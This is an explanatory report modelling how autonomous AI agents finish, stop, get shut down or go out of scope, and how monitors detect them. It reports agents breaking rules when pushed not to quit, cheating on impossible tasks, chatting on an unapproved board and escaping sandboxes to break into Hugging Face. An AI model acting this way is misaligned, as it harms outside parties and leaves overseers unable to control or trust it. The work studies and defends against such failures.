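An AI agent's log lists its attempts, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a request. Eventually the agent finishes the task, gives up, does something its operator never approved, or runs out of attempts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models these outcomes as competing events and works out what a log must contain to estimate their hazard rates. Bouke checked 22 published incidents and 102 agent evaluations, and found that none of the evaluations recorded all the data the model requires.

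### Four ways for a run to end

While a run is still going, each attempt has one of five results:

- approved completion, with probability s
- safe stopping, with probability g: the agent reports that it can't do the task, or hands it to a person, and takes no further action
- an out-of-scope effect, with probability e
- termination by a monitor, with probability d
- continuation, with whatever probability is left

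The first four end the run, so the chance that a run ends at any given attempt is h = s + g + e + d. For an out-of-scope effect to happen at the third attempt, the run has to survive two attempts first, which gives (1 − h)²e. Adding up the chances for every attempt from 1 to K, with constant rates, gives

P(out-of-scope effect within K attempts) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The term in brackets is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are out of scope. If the rates change between attempts, the formula becomes a sum over attempts, with each attempt's e multiplied by the chance that the run reaches that attempt.

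Suppose an agent can't complete its task within its rules, so s = 0, and e and g are both 0.01. With unlimited attempts, the chance of an out-of-scope effect is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. Adding a monitor with d = 0.03 lowers it to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Within 50 attempts, the chance is about 0.32 without the monitor and 0.18 with it. Such a task is therefore certain to lead to an out-of-scope effect only if the agent never gives up and nothing else stops it.

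Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested what happens when agents are discouraged from giving up. They wrote three tasks with s = 0. In one, the agent had to shrink a set of records below a size limit, which was possible only by deleting records under a legal hold. They told some agents not to leave the task unfinished, and sent those agents an automatic message to keep going whenever they tried to stop, up to six times. Across four models, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

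If all the other runs ended in a safe stop and the messages affected only stopping, this increase would require g to fall by about 70%. The messages may also have made the agents more willing to break rules, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from a lower g. In the three open-weight models, the persistent agents broke rules in 68.8% of runs when left alone and in 41.7% when a scripted user kept asking them to justify their actions. A scripted user who expressed trust and told them to carry on made no clear difference.

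A low value of g can also hide an agent's attempts to stop. In one of Bouke's incidents, a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of a configuration error, and then tried seven more times to give up. Its log would contain no safe stops, so Bouke recommends recording stop attempts separately from stops that take effect.

In the model, the monitor ends the run immediately, with no response delay. If the agent can make ten more attempts between the alarm and the shutdown, and e and g stay the same, the eventual chance of an out-of-scope effect rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. A monitor that only records what happens does not contribute to d.

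### How many attempts an operator can allow

An operator who will accept at most a probability ε of an out-of-scope effect can turn the formula around to find the largest allowable number of attempts:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If ε is at least e/h, no number of attempts exceeds the tolerance. These are the limits for the impossible task:

| Accepted chance of an out-of-scope effect | Attempts allowed without the monitor | Attempts allowed with the monitor |
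| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 11 | 13 |
| 15% | 17 | 27 |
| 20% | 25 | No limit |

At a strict tolerance, the monitor allows no extra attempts. It reduces risk by ending runs that would otherwise have continued, but when the limit is five attempts, few runs last long enough for this to matter. An operator who wants the risk below 5% would do better to lower e. Halving e to 0.005 would raise the limit with the monitor from 5 attempts to 12.

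Bouke stresses that the limit is valid only if the rates stay the same when the budget changes. An agent that knows it has three attempts left might give up sooner or take more risks, so an operator can't safely apply rates measured with a budget of 100 attempts to a budget of five.

### The agent's tendency to try and the environment's tendency to allow it

Bouke splits the rate of out-of-scope effects into two factors:

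e = a × b.

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt succeed. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run, so the agent can try again.

Two agents can have the same e for different reasons. One might go out of scope in 10% of its attempts, with access controls that block nine out of ten of those, while another might do so in 1% of its attempts, with nothing to block it. Both have e = 0.01. But if a configuration error disables the access controls, b rises to 1 for the first agent and its e rises to 0.1. With g and d unchanged, its chance of causing an out-of-scope effect within 50 attempts rises from 0.18 to 0.71, while the second agent's stays at 0.18. The operator could have seen the difference beforehand by logging blocked attempts, since the controls would have blocked about nine in every 100 of the first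 agent's attempts and none of the second's.

Experiments can change one factor while holding the other fixed. Bouke cites *The Missing Boundary*, in which 62% of runs in one set went out of scope. None did after the experimenters restored the original limits in the agent's instructions. The tools for breaking those limits still worked, so b had not changed and the whole drop came from a. In *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero by removing the opportunity. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Bouke suggests that this may have raised g, but notes that it might also have lowered a.

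Few studies measure both factors in the same runs. In one that does, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Half of the runs with an attempt therefore included a success, but b could be well below 0.5 per attempt because a run can include several attempts. If the model made ten attempts in each of those runs, a b of about 0.07 would be enough for half of them to include a success.

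The split also doesn't show how much blame belongs to the developer and how much to the operator. After being blocked once, an agent may stop trying or look harder for a way around the block, so *a* depends partly on the environment.

### Several agents at once

If ten agents each have 50 attempts at the impossible task, with the same monitor and independent outcomes, the chance that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is 1 − (1 − 0.185)¹⁰, or about 0.87. Even one attempt per agent would be too many for an operator who wanted to keep this chance below 5%, because ten attempts at e = 0.01 carry a risk of almost 10%.

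Agents running the same model on the same task are unlikely to be independent. Without independence, the chance that at least one goes out of scope could range from 0.18, if they all go out of scope in the same cases, to 1, if their failures are spread out so that every case has at least one.

Suppose half of all tasks tempt the agents strongly, so that each agent has a 0.35 chance of going out of scope on those tasks and a 0.02 chance on the rest. The average is still 0.185, but the chance that at least one of ten agents goes out of scope falls from 0.87 to about 0.58. However, the chance that five or more do so rises from 2% to 12%, which matters if responders can deal with only a few at a time.

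Ten agents with 50 attempts each might act like one agent with 500, but Bouke treats this as a hypothesis to test, because the agents may share findings and that could change the rates themselves. The comparison also assumes that the first ending of any kind stops all the agents. Under that rule, the chance of an out-of-scope effect in the example would be only 0.20, because the group would usually stop safely or trigger the monitor first. But the whole group would stop after about 20 attempts on average, often because a single agent had given up.

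### Estimating the rates from logs

A run that reaches its attempt limit is a censored observation, since nobody knows how it would have ended. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 agents one attempt each and another 100 agents two, with these made-up results:

| Attempt | Runs still going | Out-of-scope effects | Safe stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 14 |

After the first attempt, 140 runs are still going, but 70 of them have reached their limit. The evaluator wants to estimate the chance of an out-of-scope effect within two attempts. Dividing the 27 effects by all 200 runs gives 13.5%, which is too low because it counts the 70 agents without a second attempt as if they had made one and stayed within scope. Leaving out every run that reached its limit gives 27 out of 81, or 33%, which is much too high.

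The Aalen–Johansen estimator multiplies the share of ongoing runs that go out of scope at each attempt by the chance that a run lasts until that attempt, then adds the results. At the first attempt, 20 of 200 runs go out of scope, which contributes 10%. A run has a 70% chance of lasting until the second attempt, when 7 of the 70 ongoing runs, or 10%, go out of scope. This adds 7%, so the estimate is 17%.

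A more familiar method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, would give 19% if the evaluator counted safe stops as censored. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this error with patients who have an inherited blood disorder and may develop blood cancer. Some die of other causes first. Treating these patients as censored assumes that they could still have developed cancer later. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan–Meier figure as the risk if no other event could happen first. For AI agents, that would be the risk if no agent could stop safely.

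Kaplan–Meier is suitable when there is only one kind of event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used it to study when agents first claimed a reward. Each run ended at step 20 if the agent had not yet claimed one. Bouke adds competing endings to this approach.

The estimates are reliable only if the attempt limit doesn't depend on how the run is going. If an engineer ends runs that look dangerous and records them as having run out of attempts, when they belong under d, the agent will look safer than it is.

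The evaluator must also decide in advance what counts as an attempt. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts only opportunities to break a safety rule. If an agent reads 1,000 harmless files and has five chances to send data outside the company, only those five chances count, though its log has far more entries. If the next task gives it 50 such chances, a rate per log entry could badly underestimate the risk.

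### What the published record contains

Bouke looked for incidents and evaluations dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026. The search covered research papers, conference pages and publications by AI developers and safety institutes, and used public incident databases to find original sources. It ended when two rounds in a row found nothing new. Incidents were included only if a primary source, such as the developer, the evaluator or a government body, had reported them.

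Each answer was graded High if Bouke had read the original report, Medium if part of it was available or another source quoted it, and Low if there was only press or blog coverage. Bouke excluded Low-grade sources from all calculations except the overall counts. A script then used fixed rules to determine which rates each evaluation could support.

Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment. The rest happened during evaluations, internal tests and training. Six incidents involved tasks that the agent couldn't complete within its limits, and for another nine, it is unclear from the reports whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits. In 13 incidents, the agent carried on instead of stopping, and stopping is not mentioned in five reports.

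Twenty of the 22 incidents had an out-of-scope effect, and the other two were experiments designed to prevent one. Attempts that the environment blocks are rarely published as incidents, so this doesn't show that b is usually high. Nineteen incidents involved an open route to outside networks, often from an environment that should have been isolated. The reports are therefore more useful for finding common weaknesses than for estimating how often those weaknesses matter.

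The evaluations include many runs without an incident, so they should be a better source of rates. These are the counts for the information the model needs:

| Information recorded | Evaluations, out of 102 |
| --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope effects or rule-breaking shortcuts | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, fully separate from successful ones | 11 |
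| Running out of attempts, fully separate from failure | 10 |
| Step-by-step records released, at least in part | 26 |

None of the 102 evaluations met every condition. The closest was a study of 840 runs that recorded both blocked and successful attempts and counted exhausted budgets separately, but had no category for safe stopping. Bouke found 17 different units of attempt across the evaluations, from single tool calls to minutes, so even those with step-by-step records are hard to compare. In 90 of the evaluations, it is unclear whether the agent knew its budget.

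Bouke's most striking number comes from OpenAI's report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had used an unapproved message board during an evaluation with 898 tasks, of which no model had ever solved 198. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks, or 47%, and 7 of the 700 solved ones, or 1%. The ratio is about 47, and it would be the same for any number of discussed tasks:

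(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Because the 93% is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51. Bouke points out that it compares tasks, not attempts. This matters a lot because an agent stops working on a task once it solves it, but may keep trying an impossible one for hours. Suppose every attempt has a 0.001 chance of leading to a post on the board, whatever the task. If agents solve the solvable tasks at a rate of 0.1 per attempt and spend 625 attempts on each impossible one, about 1% of the solvable tasks and 46% of the impossible ones will appear on the board. The ratio is again 47, even though agents behave the same way on each attempt. We can't tell from the published figures whether impossible tasks made the agents more likely to break rules or simply gave them more time to do it.

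Bouke extracted most of the data alone. A second reader then answered the key questions for all 22 incidents. The two agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents were involved, in 77% on safe stopping, and in only 55% on whether the task was possible. Most of the disagreements on that last question were about whether a report gave enough information to decide. For 30 evaluations, the readers agreed only half the time on what counted as one attempt, so Bouke tightened the definitions and rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those with step-by-step records. Settling every doubtful answer in the evaluations' favour would raise the number that record both kinds of outcome from 20 to 27, but still none would meet every condition.

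### Whether the rates stay constant

The formula for K attempts assumes that an agent is as likely to go out of scope on its fiftieth attempt as on its first. No published data directly test this assumption, but researchers have debated a similar one about how often agents fail at tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents' success on tasks with the time people need for them. Under this rule, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, so the rule predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR's own estimate for the 80% level was 15 minutes.

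Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6. At that value, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. For people, k was about 0.37, which means a steeper decline.

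A falling rate can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent's chance of failing at each step is constant, at 1% for easy tasks and 10% for hard ones. With equal numbers of both, the average rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, even though the rate has not changed on any task.

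In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish this effect from a real decline, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. This is true even when some tasks are harder than others. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding at the two-hour task is less likely than succeeding twice at the one-hour task, and if the rate falls, it is more likely.

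Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. In an older release, the results for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the results pointed to a rise for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way. When the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on, they did so for none of the ten leading models. The analysis assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, but METR never tests the same task at two lengths. An apparent rise could instead mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

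Task failure is also a different event from an out-of-scope effect. An agent that gets stuck may be about to fail and, because it is stuck, more likely to look for a forbidden route, so falling failure rates wouldn't show that out-of-scope effects are becoming rarer too.

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, is a closer comparison. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents played ten rounds of the word game Wordle and could cheat to find the hidden answer. They often played several rounds before first cheating, which suggests that the rate of cheating rises as they explore. The evidence is limited because each model had only 20 runs and a low constant rate would also produce late first attempts.

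In Bouke's example, the chance of an out-of-scope effect depends on whether e rises or falls during the run. Suppose e averages 0.01 over 50 attempts but is 0.002 in one half and 0.018 in the other, with g and d as before. The chance is 0.25 if the higher rate comes first, but only 0.11 if it comes second, because most runs end before the second half. A constant rate of 0.01 gives 0.18.

A rising rate is still the more dangerous case for an operator who relies on short tests. An evaluator who watched only the first 25 attempts would estimate e at 0.002 and predict a 4% chance of an out-of-scope effect within 50 attempts, when the true chance is 11%. Bouke's general formula works for changing rates only if someone has measured them over the whole range.

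### After the first out-of-scope effect

Bouke's model stops at the first out-of-scope effect, which is usually when the time available for a shutdown begins. It can therefore estimate how often incidents begin, but not how they end. An analyst could estimate the outcomes by combining it with a model of detection and response. In the first example of an incident timeline, 48% of incidents reached irreversible harm. If that share applied here, an agent with an 18% chance of starting an incident would have about a 9% chance of causing irreversible harm.

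Multiplying the two numbers assumes that all out-of-scope effects are equally serious and equally likely to be stopped by responders. But a message posted to the wrong forum does less damage than a break-in at another company, and one effect can lead to more. In the Wordle experiment, agents that had cheated once almost always cheated again. By contrast, one of Anthropic's research models broke into an unrelated computer during a test, then stopped its attack when it recognised the mistake. Bouke's model ends a run at the same point whether the agent would have continued or stopped itself.

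A state-transition model, which medical statisticians call a multi-state model, could cover these later stages. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) compares multi-state models with competing-risks models. For an AI agent, "out of scope" could be a stage that leads to either shutdown or irreversible harm. Bouke's proposed log format has a field for detection, recovery or stopping after the first effect, but it counts attempts instead of hours, so an operator would also need to record the times to estimate the detection and response delays.

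## StepShield and the timing of alarms about AI agents

The detection delay starts when an agent first departs from its task. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps between that departure and a monitor's first alarm. A step is a single action by a coding agent, such as running a command or writing a file. The benchmark appeared in January 2026, and a new test set added later changed the main results considerably.

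Language models wrote all 9,429 runs in StepShield, because companies can't release their logs and real violations are too rare for statistical analysis. The runs follow 127 incident patterns. Some patterns come from unauthorised actions that team members had seen agents take at unnamed companies, and others come from public records of attacks, software flaws and AI failures. The patterns cover six kinds of violation: sending out confidential data, gaining extra permissions, misusing computing power, tampering with software that others rely on, destroying data, and leaving a hidden way back in.

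GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote each run with a violation as one of a pair, with each run 3 to 20 steps long. In the other run, the agent does the job faithfully. The prompt for the run with the violation told the model to make the agent depart from the task at a given step, so the researchers know when the initiating event happens. A separate language model then tried to find the departure. Four of the paper's authors reviewed every run where that model disagreed with the intended answer, plus a fifth of the rest. (They write in the main text that people reviewed every run, but describe this narrower review in the appendix.) The reviewers' agreement on the step was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real agents may drift away from a task over several steps, and analysts could then disagree about when the initiating event happened.

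Of the 9,429 runs, 1,278 are for developing monitors and 7,935 form a test set in which 8.1% of runs contain a violation. The other 216, half of which contain a violation, are a held-out set based on incident templates that nobody had used to develop the monitors. The main results come from this held-out set.

### Recall, early intervention rate and intervention gap

StepShield scores a monitor on three measures of its alarms:

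- recall: the share of runs with a violation in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step
- early intervention rate: among those detected runs, the share in which the first alarm comes at the departure or up to three steps later
- intervention gap: the average number of steps from the departure to the first alarm, again among detected runs, which is negative if alarms tend to come too soon

The early intervention rate leaves out violations that the monitor missed. A monitor that caught one violation in 100, at the moment it happened, would score a perfect 1.0. To get the share of all violations caught early, multiply by recall:

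share of all violations caught early = early intervention rate × recall.

This changes the ranking of two OpenAI models that Felicia and colleagues tested as monitors. The early intervention rate is higher for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1-mini (0.97 vs. 0.89), but o4-mini detects fewer violations (88% vs. 95%), so each model catches about 85% of all violations early.

The main comparison covers four monitors. A pattern matcher searches each step for 847 patterns of suspicious code. A constraint checker applies 23 kinds of rule, such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted directory. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each step along with the five before it. A hybrid runs the pattern matcher first and uses the judge only when the matcher's result is inconclusive. All four check each step before it takes effect.

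| Monitor | Recall | Early intervention rate | Share of all violations caught early | Intervention gap, steps | False alarms on clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern matcher | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% | −5.0 | 77.8% |
| Constraint checker | 24.1% | 0.08 | 2% | −5.3 | 25.0% |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% | −0.4 | 5.6% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% | −2.7 | 44.4% |

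The pattern matcher has a recall of 86%, but its early intervention rate is 0.23, while a monitor that flagged every run at a random step would score 0.24. An operator therefore can't use its alarms to tell when the agent departed from its task, and can learn little about whether it did, since the matcher also flags 78% of clean runs. The hybrid has the same problem because the matcher's confident mistakes never reach the judge.

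One set of patterns tested on one benchmark is too little evidence for Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight.

### Why an alarm before the departure counts as false

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called quickest change detection, since the early days of factory quality control. A process changes at an unknown time, and the detector should flag the change as soon as possible. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines any alarm before the change as false. Without that rule, a detector could avoid all delay by always raising an alarm at the first observation. Statisticians therefore try to minimize the average delay while keeping false alarms within a given limit.

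StepShield follows the same rule. Before the departure, the agent is doing legitimate work, and if it were stopped then, the operator would lose that work in clean runs too.

Still, some early alarms are real predictions, though StepShield would give them no credit. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a Markov model that flagged 94.7% of violations and 11.8% of safe runs, with 3.7 steps of early warning for the violations. The gap between the two percentages suggests that the model's warnings help predict violations, which is hard to claim for the pattern matcher, whose percentages were 86% and 78%.

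*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) handles this better. It marks three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the violation itself, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. It trains its monitor to intervene from the first point onwards, so a justified warning doesn't count as a mistake.

StepShield also records only the first alarm in each run. If an engineer dismissed a premature alarm and the monitor raised another at the right moment, the benchmark would not record the second one.

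### Different results on another set of runs

Felicia and colleagues also tested the monitors on 1,278 paired runs, where the judge did much worse than on the held-out set. Its false-alarm rate on clean runs rose from 5.6% to 36.4%, its recall fell from 95% to 62%, and its early intervention rate fell from 0.89 to 0.59. The pattern matcher's false-alarm rate, however, fell from 77.8% to 18.6%. The early intervention rates in the January version, 59% for the judge and 26% for the matcher, match the results on the paired runs.

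StepShield attributes this to the paired runs sharing templates with the runs used to develop the patterns, which made the clean runs too easy for the matcher and too hard for the judge. The explanation is plausible for the matcher, but the paper doesn't explain why familiar templates would make the judge's task harder. It also says that the monitors rank in the same order on both sets. This is true for early intervention, but not for false alarms, where the matcher beats the judge on the paired runs. A modeller should treat the judge's 5.6% as one of two conflicting measurements.

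### How many alarms are true

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Let p be the share of runs with a violation and f the false-alarm rate on clean runs. Then

share of alarms that are true = recall × p / (recall × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a violation. The judge flags about 95 of those 100 runs. It also flags 5.6% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is about 554, so only 15% of its alarms are true. The result depends heavily on p:

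| Monitor, with the rates used | 8.1% of runs violate | 1% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, held-out set | 60% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Judge, paired runs | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| o4-mini, held-out set | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| Pattern matcher, held-out set | 9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Felicia and colleagues report the 60% and the 9% in the first column. They call 8.1% a conservative rate, but they compare it mostly with safety benchmarks, which researchers design to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The o4-mini row looks best, but its false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm in 108 clean runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

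The table counts an alarm as true if the run contains a violation, even if the alarm is premature. If only alarms within the three-step window count, the judge's figure falls from 60% to 53% and the matcher's from 9% to 2%.

Longer runs are more likely to set off false alarms. StepShield's runs average about 13 steps. If false alarms are independent from step to step, a rate of 5.6% per run is about 0.45% per step, and a clean run of 100 steps would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies change detection to false statements by language models, gives false-alarm rates per step, which are easier to apply to runs of other lengths.

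Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives per-action error rates from real use of a coding agent. The classifier that checks the agent's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of its blocks would be correct. To limit the disruption from false alarms, Anthropic has a blocked agent look for a safer way to continue, and the system asks a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

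### From steps to a detection delay

A timeline model needs the whole distribution of Td. For the judge on the held-out set, the published rates imply roughly this:

| First alarm | Violations, out of 108 |
| --- | --- |
| Before the departure | 7 |
| At the departure or up to 3 steps later | 92 |
| More than 3 steps later | 4 |
| Never | 5 |

The intervention gap can't replace this distribution, because premature alarms cancel out late ones. A monitor that was five steps early half the time and five steps late the other half would have an average gap of zero. In a simulation, the five missed violations should get an infinite Td, and the seven premature alarms need a separate branch, because the result depends on whether someone stops the agent or dismisses the alarm.

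Each kind of violation also needs its own distribution. The judge's early intervention rate is 1.00 for destructive actions, 0.78 for data leaks and 0.72 for gaining extra permissions, though each rate comes from only about 18 runs. For some violations, including leaks, a delay of even one step may be too long.

StepShield's three-step window is a crude substitute for a deadline. Felicia and colleagues support it partly with a 2000 survey of intrusion detection, which can't show how far a language-model agent gets while someone responds. StepSafe's last preventable step differs from run to run, which makes it much closer to the critical detection point used in site security.

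StepSafe also covers newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to intervene by the last preventable step in 18.0% of unsafe runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 22.2%. They flagged 17.5% and 11.5% of safe runs, respectively. GPT-4.1-mini's figures come from a different benchmark, so these results don't show that newer models are worse monitors. Any intervention by the last preventable step also counts as a success, however premature. A monitor called ShieldAgent missed only 4.7% of unsafe runs but flagged 65% of safe ones.

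Neither benchmark measures time in minutes. Suppose each step takes 30 seconds, an engineer needs five minutes to stop the agent, and each further step has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm. The agent would take ten more steps after the alarm. Even if all the judge's early alarms came exactly at the departure, only 30% of violations (0.85 × 0.9¹⁰) would be shut down before irreversible harm. An automatic block at the departure would stop the full 85%.

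Operators could record the missing times. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling incidents with AI agents, measures in seconds how long it takes to confirm an incident and then to contain it. Real monitors can be much slower than StepShield's step-by-step setup. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes after they end. If a two-hour interaction went wrong at the start, even an accurate monitor could raise the alarm two and a half hours after the error.

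What happens after the alarm is also missing. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robot-control models by the downsides of the interventions they triggered. In its two main conditions, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening, and the monitors' ranking by timing sometimes differed from their ranking by value.

People's responses vary widely with what they are doing. In StepShield, three security engineers searched 100 runs for the first suspicious step and reached an early intervention rate of 0.92 by consensus. Finding violations was their only task, and every run contained one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who were coding when a clearly dangerous command appeared in a permission request. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal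 rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. An alarm that singled out the command would probably get more attention than a routine request. But if 85% of alarms are false, as in the example with a 1% violation rate, engineers may get used to dismissing alarms too.

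## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as an event tree

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual scanning inside the company's research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to AI agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in another round of the same test broke into Hugging Face.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated environments) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

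Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did, came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled its alarms, so a modeller has to rely on OpenAI's own account of that.

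### When the incident began

| Event | Time in 2026 (UTC) |
| --- | --- |
| First post on an unapproved message board inside OpenAI | 12 May, 17:06 |
| First internet access through OpenAI's package service | 26 May, 18:24 |
| Agents regain internet access after OpenAI's repairs | 8 July, 00:06 |
| First action that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July, 02:28 |
| First secrets from a Hugging Face production server | 11 July, 04:38 |
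| First command run on such a server | 11 July, 16:07 |
| Administrator-level access to a group of servers | around midnight, 11–12 July |
| Hugging Face's first alarm | 13 July at the latest |
| Hugging Face cuts off access | 13 July, last recovered action at 14:14 |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July |
| OpenAI's next alarm | 19 July, 12:03 |
| OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 |
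| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | 20 July |
| OpenAI discloses its part | 21 July |

Accounts of the incident give its start as May, 9 July or 11 July because they refer to different events. In May, agents that couldn't reach a file they needed began leaving notes for one another. The log that Hugging Face recovered comes from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over, and it starts on 9 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to give separate durations of about four and a half days for the campaign and two and a half inside its systems.

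OpenAI's detection delay, Td, depends heavily on when the clock starts. If it starts when agents regained internet access on 8 July, Td is 11.5 days, and the analysis leaves out the alarm of 27 June. If it starts with the first message in May, that alarm ends the delay after about 46 days, and the main failure becomes the response.

Even the hours are uncertain. Dubach's summary of the Hugging Face log gives 04:01 on 9 July as the time of the first recovered root-level command on an outside sandbox, but OpenAI's table gives 08:30 as the time agents first ran code on what appears to be the same sandbox.

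### How fast the agents moved

Hugging Face reconstructed a period of 107.8 hours. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from it, an average of 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. This rate combines the activity of hundreds of agents and counts only the actions that investigators could recover. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

The pace was also very uneven. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 1,135 actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July. A model with a constant hourly hazard rate would assign both days the same risk. Rates per attempt, like Bouke's, would account for this difference better.

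Agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in just under eight hours. (The interval is shorter if measured to the point earlier that evening when an agent gained full control of one server.) Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator or host-level access across several groups of servers. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, provides a separate check. It describes files that the vendor found and the agents had stored in public. The files were uploaded between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning and cover much the same escalation.

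To keep the agents from getting administrator-level access, someone had to detect them and cut them off within those eight hours. Hugging Face took about 46 hours from the first command, nearly six times as long. After OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, its staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to start stopping the runs. With that response time, the critical detection point would have been about two hours and twenty minutes after the first command.

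### Five barriers and what happened at each

The table follows the path of the incident. Its last column gives the other branch at each point.

| Barrier | In July 2026 | The other branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation of the test | Failed | Agents never reach the internet |
| OpenAI's monitoring and response | Failed | OpenAI stops the test before the break-in |
| The agents' own stopping | Failed for about 700 agents | The attack stays small or never starts |
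| Hugging Face's detection | Worked, but late | Agents keep their access, perhaps until OpenAI stops the runs on 19 July |
| Containment at Hugging Face | Worked | Agents return with stolen credentials |

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through a shared package service. The agents found flaws in the service that its maker didn't know about. OpenAI discovered one compromise on 5 July, took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. Less than 47 hours later, agents had found another way through. In the Markov chain with false containments, this period belongs to the state "thought contained".

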